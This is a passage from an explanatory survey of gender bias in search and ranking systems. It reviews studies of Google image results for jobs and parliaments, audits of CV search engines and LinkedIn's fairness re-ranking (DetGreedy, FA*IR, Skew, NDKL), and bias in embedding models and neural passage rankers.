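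### Beliefs and hiring choices

Vlasceanu and Amodio then tested whether such results change what people think. They showed 130 Americans mock Google pages for four professions that few people know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Each page showed either nine men for every woman, as in the Hungarian results, or equal numbers, as in the Icelandic results. Before and after seeing the page, participants said whether a woman or a man was more likely to do the job. They then chose between a female and a male applicant based on photographs.

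After seeing a balanced page, participants named a woman as the more likely worker in 58% of their answers, compared with 31% after a male-dominated page. They had assumed from the start that these workers were men, and the male-dominated page hardly changed their answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that balanced results can remove a male stereotype than that male-dominated results create one.

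The effect on hiring was large, about 25 percentage points. The test statistics imply that participants chose the woman roughly 64% of the time after seeing a balanced page and 39% of the time after a male-dominated one. Vlasceanu and Amodio attribute about two-thirds of this effect to the change in beliefs about who does the job. That share is less certain than the total effect because the researchers randomly assigned the pages but not the beliefs, so anything else that influenced both the belief and the choice would distort the estimate.

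Another experiment, with 137 people, compared pages that were 90% male with pages that were 70% female, the proportion in Belgium. This time the mostly male pages shifted beliefs towards men, but the mostly female pages shifted them towards women about three times as much. In a final experiment, with 128 people, participants hired women more often after seeing mostly female pages.

Obscure professions suit the experiment because people have no prior knowledge to weigh against the pictures, but this probably also makes the effects larger than in ordinary searches. For familiar occupations, replacing an all-male page with an all-female one changed estimates by only about 7 percentage points. Participants also answered the same question about gender before and after each page, so some may have guessed the purpose and adjusted their answers.

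### Pictures of parliaments

Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, applied a similar method to politics. In the first week of August 2023, they searched Google from 56 countries for the name of each chamber of parliament plus the word "person", in the country's main language. For the United States, the queries were "house of representatives person" and "senate person". Adding "person" steered Google away from pictures of buildings without using a term such as "politician", which has a grammatical gender in many languages. Half of the countries had two chambers, so there were 84 queries. The first 75 results for each query gave a total of 6,363 images of 58,343 people.

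Amazon's Rekognition program found the faces and labelled each one male or female by appearance. The researchers labelled a sample of 300 themselves and agreed closely with the program (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.92). They cite an earlier test in which Rekognition labelled the gender of 95% of women and 99% of men correctly. With those error rates, a set of pictures with 30% women would appear to have 29.2%, so mislabelling probably matters little. The researchers did not label race, partly for ethical reasons and partly because few governments publish the racial make-up of their parliaments.

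Women's average share of the people in an image was 29.2% for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers. Both figures are far below half, but slightly above women's 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide. The researchers also compared each chamber's pictures with its actual members:

| Women's share of the pictures | Chambers |
|---|---|
| No significant difference from their share of seats | 43 |
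| Below their share of seats | 20 |
| Above their share of seats | 21 |

The US House of Representatives was among the 43. For the US Senate, the share of women in the pictures was 5.8 percentage points too low (95% confidence interval: 0.07 to 11.6).

Google's image results mirror legislatures accurately on average, but Rohrbach and colleagues' conclusion that they accurately mirror most legislatures is too strong. The audit found 41 significant differences in 84 tests, whereas chance alone would produce about 4. It could easily have missed gaps of 4 or 5 points if other chambers had intervals similar to the Senate's, which extends almost 6 points either way. Google's results therefore differ from many parliaments, about as often in women's favour as against them.

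The researchers repeated the audit in March 2024 for 20 chambers in 11 countries. To account for random variation in Google's results, they ran each query at the same time in 20 automated browsers in each of 11 locations. Women's average share of the pictures was 22.5% for lower chambers and 27.0% for upper ones. This share rose by half a point for each additional percentage point of women in a chamber, so the pictures for parliaments with 20% and 40% women would differ by only 10 points. Pictures of visitors, staff and former members could have reduced this difference. The estimate is uncertain despite the 152,098 images, because they represent only 20 chambers, and the simple correlation across those chambers (0.33) was not significant.

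A preprint of the paper, *Finding the white male* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2024), used the same first audit and stressed that Google consistently under-represents women, whereas the 2026 version calls the evidence mixed. The 2026 version distinguishes "absolute" under-representation, where women's share of the results is below 50%, from "relative" under-representation, where it is below their share of seats.

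Image searches for individual politicians show a similar pattern to searches for parliaments. In *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025) searched by name for all 5,883 candidates in the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Women were 42.5% of the candidates but 38.7% of the people in the images. Because many images also showed other people, searches for female candidates returned about as many men as women. Searches for male candidates returned clearly more men than women.

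### What voters infer from extreme pages

The 2026 paper includes two online experiments on how such pages affect voters. In the first, 304 Americans and 303 Britons spent at least 20 seconds looking at a mock results page for their own lower chamber. The page showed either equal numbers of women and men or one woman for every nine men. The pictures came from the Swiss and Australian searches, so that participants would be unlikely to recognise anyone. Participants estimated the share of women in the chamber before and after seeing the page.

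People who saw the male-dominated page then underestimated women's share by an average of 10.9 percentage points, compared with an average error of 0.1 points after the balanced page. Participants' estimates had been reasonable beforehand, so the male-dominated page made them less accurate.

The other experiment, with 781 Americans, added race. Participants saw a page with few women, few nonwhite politicians, or few of either, or a balanced control page. This time they gave estimates only after seeing the page, so that an earlier guess could not influence them. Compared with the control group, those who saw few women estimated women's share of the House 11.5 points lower, and those who saw few nonwhite politicians estimated the nonwhite share 10.6 points lower. Those who saw few of either estimated the women's share 9.5 points lower and the nonwhite share 12.5 points lower.

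The researchers also asked how likely women and nonwhite candidates were to win elections, and whether participants felt the government listened to people like them. In both experiments, lower estimates of a group's share went along with lower ratings of its candidates' chances. In the first experiment, the search page's indirect effect on these ratings, through the estimates, was 0.17 on a scale from −5 to 5, which is small. The effect on feeling heard was 0.19 on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, Republicans misjudged the groups' shares as others did, but did not feel less heard.

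These pages were much more extreme than Google's real results, as Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledge. In the first experiment, the share of women differed by 40 percentage points between the two versions, and estimates differed by about 11 points. If the effect is proportional, the 5.8-point gap for the US Senate would lower estimates by about 1.6 points.

### Is a page that mirrors an unequal parliament biased?

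If women hold 29% of the seats and appear in 29% of the pictures, the search results meet a target based on seats but fall 21 percentage points short of an equal split between women and men. Rohrbach and colleagues leave open whether a search engine should correct such a shortfall or reproduce it.

The argument for accuracy is that people who search for members of a parliament want to know who the members are, and a page that is half female would give a false impression of a parliament that is not. It could also hide the inequality that reformers want voters to notice. Anyone can check a target based on seats, whereas equal shares require a decision about which groups to equalise. Rohrbach and colleagues mention gender, race, ethnicity and religion, and a page with a dozen pictures can hardly balance them all.

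There is also some evidence that accurate systems improve people's own judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people to estimate what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. After working with an accurate program, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the program's answer. Working with a biased program shifted their estimates in the direction of its bias.

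The argument against mirroring is that pictures also suggest who belongs in politics. Rohrbach and colleagues worry that people who search for politicians and find nobody like themselves may be less inclined to stand for election, which would help keep both parliament and its pictures unchanged. On this view, an accurate page can still do harm. The present shares also result partly from past exclusion, so copying them is not a neutral choice.

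The experiments with voters weaken the accuracy argument in one respect. People who saw the balanced page, which exaggerated women's share of the chamber, still estimated that share nearly correctly, so viewers evidently don't treat a page of pictures as a statistic. But the experiments don't show that mirroring does harm, because no group saw a page with the real share of women. A direct test would compare a page with 29% women to a balanced one and measure whether women's perceived chances differ.

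Whether image results should aim for accuracy or equality depends largely on the query. For "person", both targets are about half women, so results that are 90% male are biased under either one. A query that names a parliament refers to its present members, so the seat share seems the better default. A balanced page would certainly be inaccurate, while the harm of an accurate one is untested. "Politician" and "leader" are harder cases because, like "CEO", they can refer to people who hold power now or to people who could.

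### The proposed feedback loop

Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that society, search results and users form a cycle in which inequality sustains itself. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a similar "circular logic" in politics. The full loop has six links, and the evidence for them differs greatly:

1. **An unequal society produces unequal pictures.** The correlations across countries and parliaments fit this idea, but no experiment can assign inequality to countries. The cause is plausible and inferred.
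2. **The search engine passes the imbalance on or enlarges it.** The differences between Google, Bing, Yandex and Baidu suggest that the engine matters. How much the ranking adds is unknown.
3. **The results change what people believe.** Experiments support this link directly, though mostly with extreme pages and immediate questions. For occupations, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that some effect was still visible three days later.
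4. **Beliefs change decisions.** The hiring experiments show an effect on hypothetical choices about unfamiliar jobs. In the Swiss elections, Rohrbach and colleagues found no relation between the share of women in a candidate's image results and the candidate's votes. That is not a direct test of the loop, because it concerns pictures of one candidate and not of a whole parliament.
5. **Clicks change the ranking.** Google's internal slides, an exhibit in the US government's court case against the company, explain that image search logs hovers and clicks and that its engineers learn from them. The court's ruling, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, calls such data the "raw material" for improving search. Experiments have also found that people prefer pictures that match a job's stereotype. But no study has shown that such clicks made Google's results more male.
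6. **Decisions and new pictures feed the next round.** If fewer women win office or get hired, photographers have fewer women to photograph. No study has followed this process from beginning to end.

Douglas Guilbeault, who led the large study of Google images for social categories, told Stanford University (2024) that when people upload or click on pictures of female nurses or male bankers, similar pictures become more likely to appear in later searches. This is a reasonable inference from how search engines learn, but his experiments measured people's beliefs, not later changes in the ranking.

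Even if every link in the loop exists, inequality need not grow. In the voter experiment, estimates moved by a little over a quarter of the difference between the pages. At that rate, if a page showed 10 points too few women, viewers' estimates would fall by about 3 points. If people then produced new pictures that matched their beliefs exactly, the next page would be 3 points off and the one after that about 1 point. With these numbers, the distortion would fade unless society kept renewing it. For the loop to enlarge the imbalance, the effects of repeated exposure would have to accumulate, or the ranking would have to amplify the imbalance in its data.

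Glickman and Sharot produced both effects in the laboratory. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. When new participants worked with this network, their own rate of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%, and reached 61% in the last round. People who learned from other people's answers did not become more biased.

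The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its bias was also 3 points, but when they used random labels with the same bias, it chose "sad" every time. If a program can't tell the cases apart, it makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common answer. A search engine that learns from noisy clicks could exaggerate a small preference for pictures of men in the same way, although ranking many pictures is a different task from choosing between two labels.

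## Searching for job candidates

Recruiters search databases of CVs and profiles, and may never contact a candidate who ranks too low. Unlike image search, these systems usually show each candidate's job title, skills and experience, so outside researchers can compare women and men with similar qualifications.

### Gender and rank on three CV search engines

For *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), Chen, Ma and colleagues searched for 35 job titles in 20 American cities on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, three job sites where recruiters can search for candidates. They collected data on about 855,000 candidates.

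The researchers tested for two kinds of unfairness. Individual unfairness means that a woman ranks lower than a man with the same visible qualifications. Group unfairness means that women as a group rank lower than men, whatever the reason. A ranking can have either one without the other. If the men in a search have more experience and the site rewards experience, women will rank lower as a group even though the site ranks each woman as it would a man with the same record. A group comparison can also miss a penalty against individual women if the women have better records than the men.

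To measure individual unfairness, the researchers fitted a model of the form

$$\log_2(\text{position})=a+b\,m+\text{terms for the visible qualifications}$$

where $m$ is the estimated probability that the candidate is a man. A negative $b$ means that men rank higher than comparable women. The qualifications include education, experience, when the candidate last changed the CV, and how well the job title and skills match the query.

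| Site | $b$ in the top 100 | Position of a man comparable to a woman at position 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Indeed | −0.042 | 48.6 |
| Monster | −0.028 | 49.0 |
| CareerBuilder | −0.071 | 47.6 |

The penalty is small, at less than half a position for a candidate at position 10 on all three sites. By comparison, a job title that fully matches the query cuts a candidate's position number by about 30% on Indeed and nearly 60% on Monster. But the penalty is consistent across the 12 versions of the model that Chen and colleagues fitted. These covered the top 100 and the top 1,000 on each site, with all candidates and with a subset of closely matched women and men. The coefficient was negative in all 12 and statistically significant in 11.

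The matched candidates also show how much the two kinds of unfairness can differ. In CareerBuilder's top 1,000, the average position was 248 for women and 210 for men, a gap of 38 positions. Among matched candidates, the gap was less than one position. Part of the original gap may not be unfairness of either kind, because the averages pool all searches and CareerBuilder's lists vary greatly in length. If women appear more often in long lists, their average position number will be higher even when they rank as well as men within each list.

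Chen and colleagues also found that the sites do not use a candidate's inferred gender as an explicit ranking feature, so the remaining penalty probably comes from information that correlates with gender. The researchers could only control for what recruiters see, so the cause could be data that recruiters don't see, such as how often recruiters clicked on a profile.

### How LinkedIn measures skew

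*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a method that LinkedIn built into Talent Search, its search tool for recruiters, to correct the rankings directly. For each query, the system finds all members who meet the recruiter's criteria and calculates the share of each inferred gender among them. It uses these shares as the target for the top results, so if 40% of the matching members are women, about 40% of the top results should be women too.

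The simplest of their measures is Skew. For a group $g$ and the top $k$ results, it is

$$\text{Skew}_g@k=\ln\frac{\text{share of } g \text{ in the top } k}{\text{target share of } g}$$

A Skew of zero means the group has its target share, and a negative Skew means it has less. Because Skew is a logarithm, twice the target share and half the target share give values of equal size, 0.69 and −0.69. These figures use the natural logarithm, while the paper's own example uses base 10 and gives −0.3 for half the target share. MinSkew is the lowest Skew of any group.

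Skew describes only one cut-off at a time. A second measure, normalised discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence, or NDKL, covers the whole list. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the top $i$ results, this is

$$d_i=\sum_g s_{g,i}\,\ln\frac{s_{g,i}}{t_g}$$

where $s_{g,i}$ is the group's share of the top $i$ and $t_g$ is its target share. NDKL averages these divergences, using the same logarithmic discount as DCG to give more weight to the top of the list:

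$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\frac{d_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad Z=\sum_i\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Suppose the target is 40% women and the system ranks five candidates in the order man, man, man, woman, woman.

| Results counted | Share of women | Skew for women | Divergence $d_i$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0% | undefined | 0.511 | 1.000 |
| Top 2 | 0% | undefined | 0.511 | 0.631 |
| Top 3 | 0% | undefined | 0.511 | 0.500 |
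| Top 4 | 25% | −0.47 | 0.050 | 0.431 |
| Top 5 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.387 |

The weighted divergences add up to 1.11 and the weights to 2.95, so NDKL is 0.38. Skew for the top five is zero because two of the five are women, but NDKL also reflects the women's low positions. Skew is undefined when a group is absent because zero has no logarithm, so a program needs a small adjustment to handle this.

NDKL doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage. With a target of equal shares, a list that favours men gets the same value as its mirror image that favours women. NDKL also has no natural unit, whereas a Skew of −0.47 means that a group has 62.5% of its target share. But NDKL can handle any number of groups at once, which also makes it useful for comparing age or political groups in rankings of political arguments.

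### Re-ranking to a target

LinkedIn's algorithm, DetGreedy, starts with the candidates' relevance scores and builds a new list from the top down. For the top $k$ results, a group with target share $t$ has a minimum of $t\times k$ rounded down and a maximum of $t\times k$ rounded up. At each position, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It checks whether any group would fall below its minimum if the next candidate came from another group.
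2. If so, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups at risk.
3. If not, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

In the example above, suppose the men score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90, and the women 0.85 and 0.82. Positions 1 and 2 go to men, because neither group would fall below its minimum. At position 3, the women's minimum is 1.2 rounded down, which is one, so the woman with 0.85 goes there. Position 4 goes to the last man. At position 5, the women's minimum rises to two, so the other woman goes there. The new order is man, man, woman, man, woman, and NDKL falls from 0.38 to 0.29.

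NDKL doesn't fall to zero, partly because the first position holds only one person and so can't be 40% female. But the order man, woman, man, woman, man would also meet every minimum and maximum, and its NDKL is only 0.18. Within these limits, DetGreedy puts candidates with higher scores first. If one group has slightly higher scores throughout, each member of the other group will tend to appear at the last position the rule allows.

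DetGreedy always meets the minimums with up to three groups, provided there are enough candidates, but it can fail with four or more. Suppose the targets are 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, and members of the two smallest groups have the highest scores and take the first two places. At position 3, both larger groups need their first member, but there is only one place. Geyik and colleagues also proposed algorithms that plan further ahead, and proved that one of them always meets the minimums. But in simulations with two to ten groups, DetGreedy had the highest nDCG of the corrected rankings, so avoiding these failures reduces relevance somewhat.

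LinkedIn chose DetGreedy because it was simple to implement and because a live test of several algorithms would have been less practical. DetGreedy can fail with four or more groups, but this did not matter because LinkedIn was balancing only two genders. The company tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, a random half of whom saw corrected rankings.

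| Measure | Original ranking | Corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimums at every position | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent and messages accepted | baseline | within 1%, no significant difference |

On average, the worst-off gender's representation rose from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. LinkedIn then extended the correction to all users of its recruiting product worldwide.

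The test is strong evidence that the algorithm works as intended, but weaker evidence of bias in the original ranking. MinSkew is calculated for the worst-off gender in each search, which may be men, so the average of −0.259 does not show that women were disadvantaged. Chance alone can also make MinSkew negative. If 30% of a large pool are women and a system picks 100 people at random, the average MinSkew is roughly −0.09. A random order would also often miss a minimum somewhere in the list, so some of the 67% of searches that failed may have had no systematic bias.

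The message counts suggest that recruiters were about as satisfied as before. They don't show whether women received more messages, because the paper reports only totals.

Correcting the final list is practical because the same program works with any ranking model, and engineers don't have to remove every trace of gender from the training data. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), Monster did not correct its recommendations in this way. Its marketing team tried to attract a diverse range of users instead, and the company relied on employers to report whether the candidates they received were representative.

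### An outside audit of LinkedIn

LinkedIn's results came from its own staff, but Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the tool that limits each search to the account holder's extended network. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates and inferred gender mainly from first names. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 5,700 profiles by hand, and the inferred gender matched their labels 95% of the time.

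Calculating Skew requires complete lists of matching candidates, because each group's target share is based on the whole list. The researchers therefore wrote detailed queries that returned fewer than 1,000 results, and used the 12 lists in which less than 1% of the candidates were hidden from them. Women were usually below their target share in the first 25 results. Average MinSkew was significantly worse than LinkedIn's reported −0.011 at every page boundary they tested, up to the top 100.

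Labelling errors are unlikely to explain this, because random errors make both the top results and the full list look more mixed, which brings Skew closer to zero. Rounding explains part of it. If 10% of the candidates are women, DetGreedy's minimum for the top 25 is two women, or 8%, which gives a Skew of −0.22. Behzad and colleagues allowed for rounding by subtracting the best Skew attainable at each position, and the result for women at the very top was still well below LinkedIn's figure.

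They describe DetGreedy as always taking the next candidate from the most under-represented group, without comparing scores between groups. The published algorithm does compare scores whenever no group is about to fall below its minimum. It would therefore let higher-scoring men take the first few places even when it works as intended. This can't easily explain a gap that persists to the top 100, where rounding has little effect. LinkedIn may have changed its method since 2019, or may apply other ranking rules afterwards.

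The imbalance nearly disappeared after about 75 to 100 results, and Behzad and colleagues infer from this that LinkedIn probably still corrects for gender. This inference is weak because many of the lists were short, and a group's share of the top $k$ must approach its share of the full list as $k$ approaches the list's length, with or without a correction. Six of the eight most complete lists they gathered for this purpose had fewer than 200 candidates.

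In the same audit, the researchers repeated their queries over five days and measured what fraction of the first day's top candidates had dropped out. In the top 25 and the top 50, that fraction was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men. A recruiter who returns on another day is therefore less likely to find the same women again than the same men. The researchers couldn't tell whether candidates disappeared because someone hired them or because the ranking changed.

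### The minimum-share rule of FA\*IR

An earlier method, *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), sets only a minimum for a protected group and tolerates shortfalls that could be due to chance. It starts from a share $p$ that a law or an employer sets for the group. At each position in the ranking, it calculates how likely it would be to see so few protected candidates up to that point if each place went to one with probability $p$. The ranking fails if this likelihood is 10% or less at any position.

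For example, with $p=0.4$ the chance that the top four contain no women is $0.6^4$, or 13%, so such a list passes. For the top five the chance is 8%, so at least one of the first five must be a woman. The rule is much looser than LinkedIn's:

| Women required | By which position, LinkedIn's minimum for a 40% target | By which position, FA\*IR with $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
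| 3 | 8 | 12 |

The algorithm keeps separate queues for protected and other candidates, each sorted by score. At each position, it takes the best protected candidate if the table requires one, and otherwise the best candidate from either queue. Because every position is tested, even a fair list has many chances to fail. Zehlike and colleagues therefore use a stricter significance threshold. For a list of 100 candidates and $p=0.5$, they lower it from 10% to about 2%, which moves the first required woman from position 4 to position 6.

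FA\*IR sets a minimum for the protected group but no maximum, so it never pushes that group down, even if the group holds most of the top places. LinkedIn's method applies to all groups equally and would correct such a list. FA\*IR's minimum suits a legal quota for an excluded group, while LinkedIn's two-sided target suits a company that wants each page to reflect the pool of candidates.

Zehlike and colleagues tested their method on several datasets, including German credit records. When people were sorted by credit rating alone, those under 25 held 9% of the top 100 places. With $p=0.2$ they held 15%, and nDCG remained above 0.998. Another test ranked 1,000 people by their risk of reoffending as predicted by a program called COMPAS, with the lowest risk first. With $p=0.5$, the share of African Americans rose from 25% to 46%. nDCG was still 0.986, but the person who lost the most by the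 researchers' measure fell 319 positions. An average such as nDCG can therefore stay high even when some people fall far down the ranking.

### Names and gendered wording in embedding models

Newer tools often match candidates to jobs with embedding models, the kind used in dense retrievers. Small differences in wording can change how these models rank a candidate. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) added names associated with different races and genders to English CVs. The models most often favoured names associated with white people and with men. Bias can also arise when a language model writes or scores the CV. Guilbeault and colleagues, who measured the age gap in Google's images, found that ChatGPT presented women as younger and less experienced in the CVs it wrote, and gave higher ratings to older men.

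Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, point out that Wilson and Caliskan did not check how well the models found suitable candidates. Their own benchmark measures both this and demographic bias. The researchers, who work at the freelancing platform Malt, used statistics from 660,000 real profiles to guide a language model that wrote artificial ones. The benchmark contains 4,019 artificial profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch, along with 200 short queries and 200 longer project descriptions, called briefs. A language model rated how well every profile fitted every query. On a sample of 80 pairs, its ratings agreed with those of three human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

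To measure bias, the researchers created 669 counterfactual twins, copies of profiles that differ only in gendered wording. In French, for example, "un consultant expérimenté" becomes "une consultante expérimentée". For each query, they ranked the masculine and feminine versions separately against the same competitors. This method needs no target gender distribution, since two people with the same qualifications should get the same rank regardless of their gender's share of the corpus.

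Three measures describe the difference between the versions:

- **Overlap:** Among the cases in which at least one version reaches the top 10, this is the fraction in which both do. A value of 1 means that changing the gender never moves a profile into or out of the top 10.
- **Rank shift:** This is the average number of positions between the two versions, regardless of which ranks higher.
- **Direction:** The researchers order all non-zero shifts by size and give the smallest the weight 1, the next 2, and so on. They subtract the total weight of the shifts that favour the masculine version from the total for the feminine version, then divide by the sum of both. The result runs from −1, if every shift favours the masculine version, to 1.

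Suppose the feminine version ranks 10 places lower for one query, 4 places lower for another and 1 place higher for a third. The weights are 3, 2 and 1, so direction is (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67. The average rank shift is 5.

In English and Dutch, changing the candidate's gender made almost no difference. Overlap was 1 for all 11 models, and the average shift was less than half a position. The English twins differ only in a few pronouns. Some models still had a direction close to 1 or −1 in English, because many tiny shifts in one direction produce an extreme value even though they hardly affect anyone. Direction should therefore be reported together with the rank shift.

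The differences were large in French, Spanish and German, which mark gender in job titles and often in adjectives. The table gives the results for briefs, with the languages in that order.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | nDCG, top 10 | Overlap | Direction | Rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed small | 33 | 0.54 | 0.75, 1.00, 0.79 | −0.15, 0.02, −0.21 | 127, 100, 141 |
| Arctic Embed medium | 109 | 0.59 | 0.62, 0.73, 0.84 | −0.03, 0.25, 0.26 | 162, 166, 142 |
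| E5 small | 118 | 0.46 | 0.00, 0.33, 0.00 | −0.93, −0.97, −0.97 | 310, 369, 457 |
| E5 base | 278 | 0.47 | 0.20, 0.41, 0.25 | −0.99, −0.98, −0.97 | 525, 471, 442 |
| Arctic Embed large | 335 | 0.61 | 0.67, 0.72, 0.78 | 0.03, 0.40, 0.03 | 109, 102, 113 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 475 | 0.60 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.74 | −0.82, −0.78, −0.70 | 198, 205, 168 |
| E5 large | 560 | 0.53 | 0.14, 0.41, 0.50 | −0.96, −0.90, −0.87 | 431, 341, 296 |
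| Arctic Embed v2 large | 568 | 0.72 | 0.74, 0.53, 0.73 | −0.04, 0.12, −0.10 | 114, 121, 113 |
| BGE-m3 | 568 | 0.53 | 0.59, 0.64, 0.61 | −0.36, −0.29, −0.53 | 152, 163, 176 |
| PPLX Embed | 596 | 0.65 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.73 | −0.24, −0.11, −0.03 | 122, 109, 97 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 596 | 0.65 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.72 | −0.22, −0.21, −0.46 | 106, 80, 123 |

Larger models are not consistently fairer. The five models with 560 to 596 million parameters range in direction from −0.96 to −0.04 in French. The three E5 models strongly favour masculine wording whatever their size, so training data and design probably matter more than size. Arctic Embed v2 large was the best at finding suitable candidates and had little directional bias, so a fairer model doesn't have to return less relevant results. However, its overlap in Spanish was only 0.53, which means it often moved individual profiles into or out of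 the top 10 even without favouring one gender overall.

Query length also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. In French, the direction for E5 large was −0.56 with short queries and −0.96 with briefs. Qwen3 slightly favoured feminine wording in French and Spanish with short queries, and masculine wording with briefs.

Jouanneau and colleagues link the masculine advantage to earlier research in which embeddings placed feminine job titles further from their English translations than masculine ones. Mismatched wording may be a simpler, additional cause. If a client asks for a "consultant" (the masculine form), a profile that says "consultante" matches less closely, much as "chairwoman" does not match "chairman" in a word search.

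Several results need caution. Most of the large rank shifts occur far below the positions a recruiter would look at. The first three Arctic models were trained mainly on English, so their rankings may be stable in other languages only because the models barely detect grammatical gender. The twins also leave out names, career breaks and other signals, so a good score covers only one of the ways a model can disadvantage women. Research on ranking text passages addresses the separate question of how dense retrievers encode gender internally.

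### Bias in the embeddings themselves

In another audit, *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) measured embeddings without ranking anyone. Yadav compared six models, four of which had received extra training by one of two methods. The methods were knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, and binary classification, in which it learns to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of documents.

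Yadav used 99,000 biographies to measure how similar men's and women's biographies were within each of 28 professions. The average similarity was 0.776 for the original E5 base model, 0.764 after binary classification and 0.599 after distillation. Similarity fell in all 28 professions after distillation. Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias, while binary classification has no detectable effect on the same model.

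The evidence for this is weak. Similarity between men's and women's biographies would also fall if distillation spread all biographies further apart, including those of two men. When Yadav adjusted the embeddings for such overall changes, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. A test with stereotyped sentences found differences in the same direction for professions, but they were small (0.013 or less) and came from 24 comparisons without a correction for multiple testing. The study also didn't measure whether any woman would rank lower.

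Its most useful contribution may be a warning about treating pairs of biographies as independent evidence. An early version of the analysis did this with up to 290 million pairs for one profession, so a difference of only 0.0046 in average similarity had a p-value near zero. But each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so the real sample was far smaller. Yadav corrected this by comparing the models across the 28 professions.

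### What a fair ranking can't fix

A ranking determines whom recruiters see, but recruiters choose whom to contact. If a page shows three women and seven men, matching the target exactly, and the recruiter is twice as likely to contact a man as a comparable woman, only about 18% of the messages will go to women.

Experiments can separate people's gender preferences from the effect of the ranking by showing them identical profiles with different genders. In *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), participants chose four of eight candidates to recommend to a friend. The researchers varied the proportion of women and men, and randomly assigned the gender and order of the profiles. Balancing the list removed the bias for some professions but had no effect on others, where participants still preferred one gender.

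Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested fair rankings, including DetGreedy, in simulated hiring with data from the freelancing site TaskRabbit. Fair rankings generally led participants to select more candidates from the under-represented group, but the benefit depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles. Correcting the ranking is therefore worthwhile, but it does not guarantee that candidates from both groups are hired evenly.

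A target based on matching candidates also can't correct for bias in the recruiter's criteria. If a recruiter requires ten years' experience in a job that few women held ten years ago, the search excludes most women before LinkedIn's system calculates the target. The ranking will then reproduce the imbalance that the criteria created, and its Skew will still be zero.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems for recruiting and filtering candidates as high-risk, but the resulting duties will not apply until 2 December 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). New York City already requires audits of automated hiring tools under its Local Law 144. Behzad and colleagues note that elsewhere in the United States it is often unclear how existing hiring law applies to digital tools, and they cite a lawsuit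 against the software company Workday as an example. Jouanneau and colleagues state that their benchmark is not a conformity assessment under the AI Act, so passing it would not settle whether a system complies with the Act.

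## Gender bias in ranking text passages

A text can favour one gender through the people it mentions. A search for "how important is a governor?" may return a passage that refers to the governor as "he" throughout, which may lead the reader to think of governors as men. To measure such bias, researchers count the gendered words in the passages that a model ranks near the top. They mostly compare models with each other, because there is no official figure for how often a good answer about governors should mention women.

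### The first experiment

In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) tested whether neural rankers, which learn relevance from examples, return more text about men than BM25 does. They used MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million passages with real questions from the search engine Bing and human labels for relevant passages. They ranked the passages with BM25 and with six neural models that reordered BM25's results. Two were versions of BERT, a language model that processes the query and passage together, and four were older networks that start from the public GloVe word embeddings.

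Rekabsaz and Schedl wanted queries that don't refer to a gender, because a query such as "who was the king of ancient rome" should return text about a man. Three online workers classified 3,924 candidate queries, and the researchers kept the 1,765 that most judged non-gendered, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect".

They then gave every passage a male and a female magnitude, using 32 words for each gender, such as "he" and "man" or "she" and "woman". In the word-count version, the male magnitude of a passage $d$ is

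$$mag^m(d)=\sum_{w}\log \#(w,d)$$

where the sum runs over the male words in the passage and $\#(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs. The logarithm keeps one passage with twenty pronouns from dominating the result. Under the published formula, however, a word that occurs once adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A passage with a single "he" therefore counts as having no male content. The Boolean version avoids this, because the magnitude is 1 if the passage contains any male word and 0 if it contains none.

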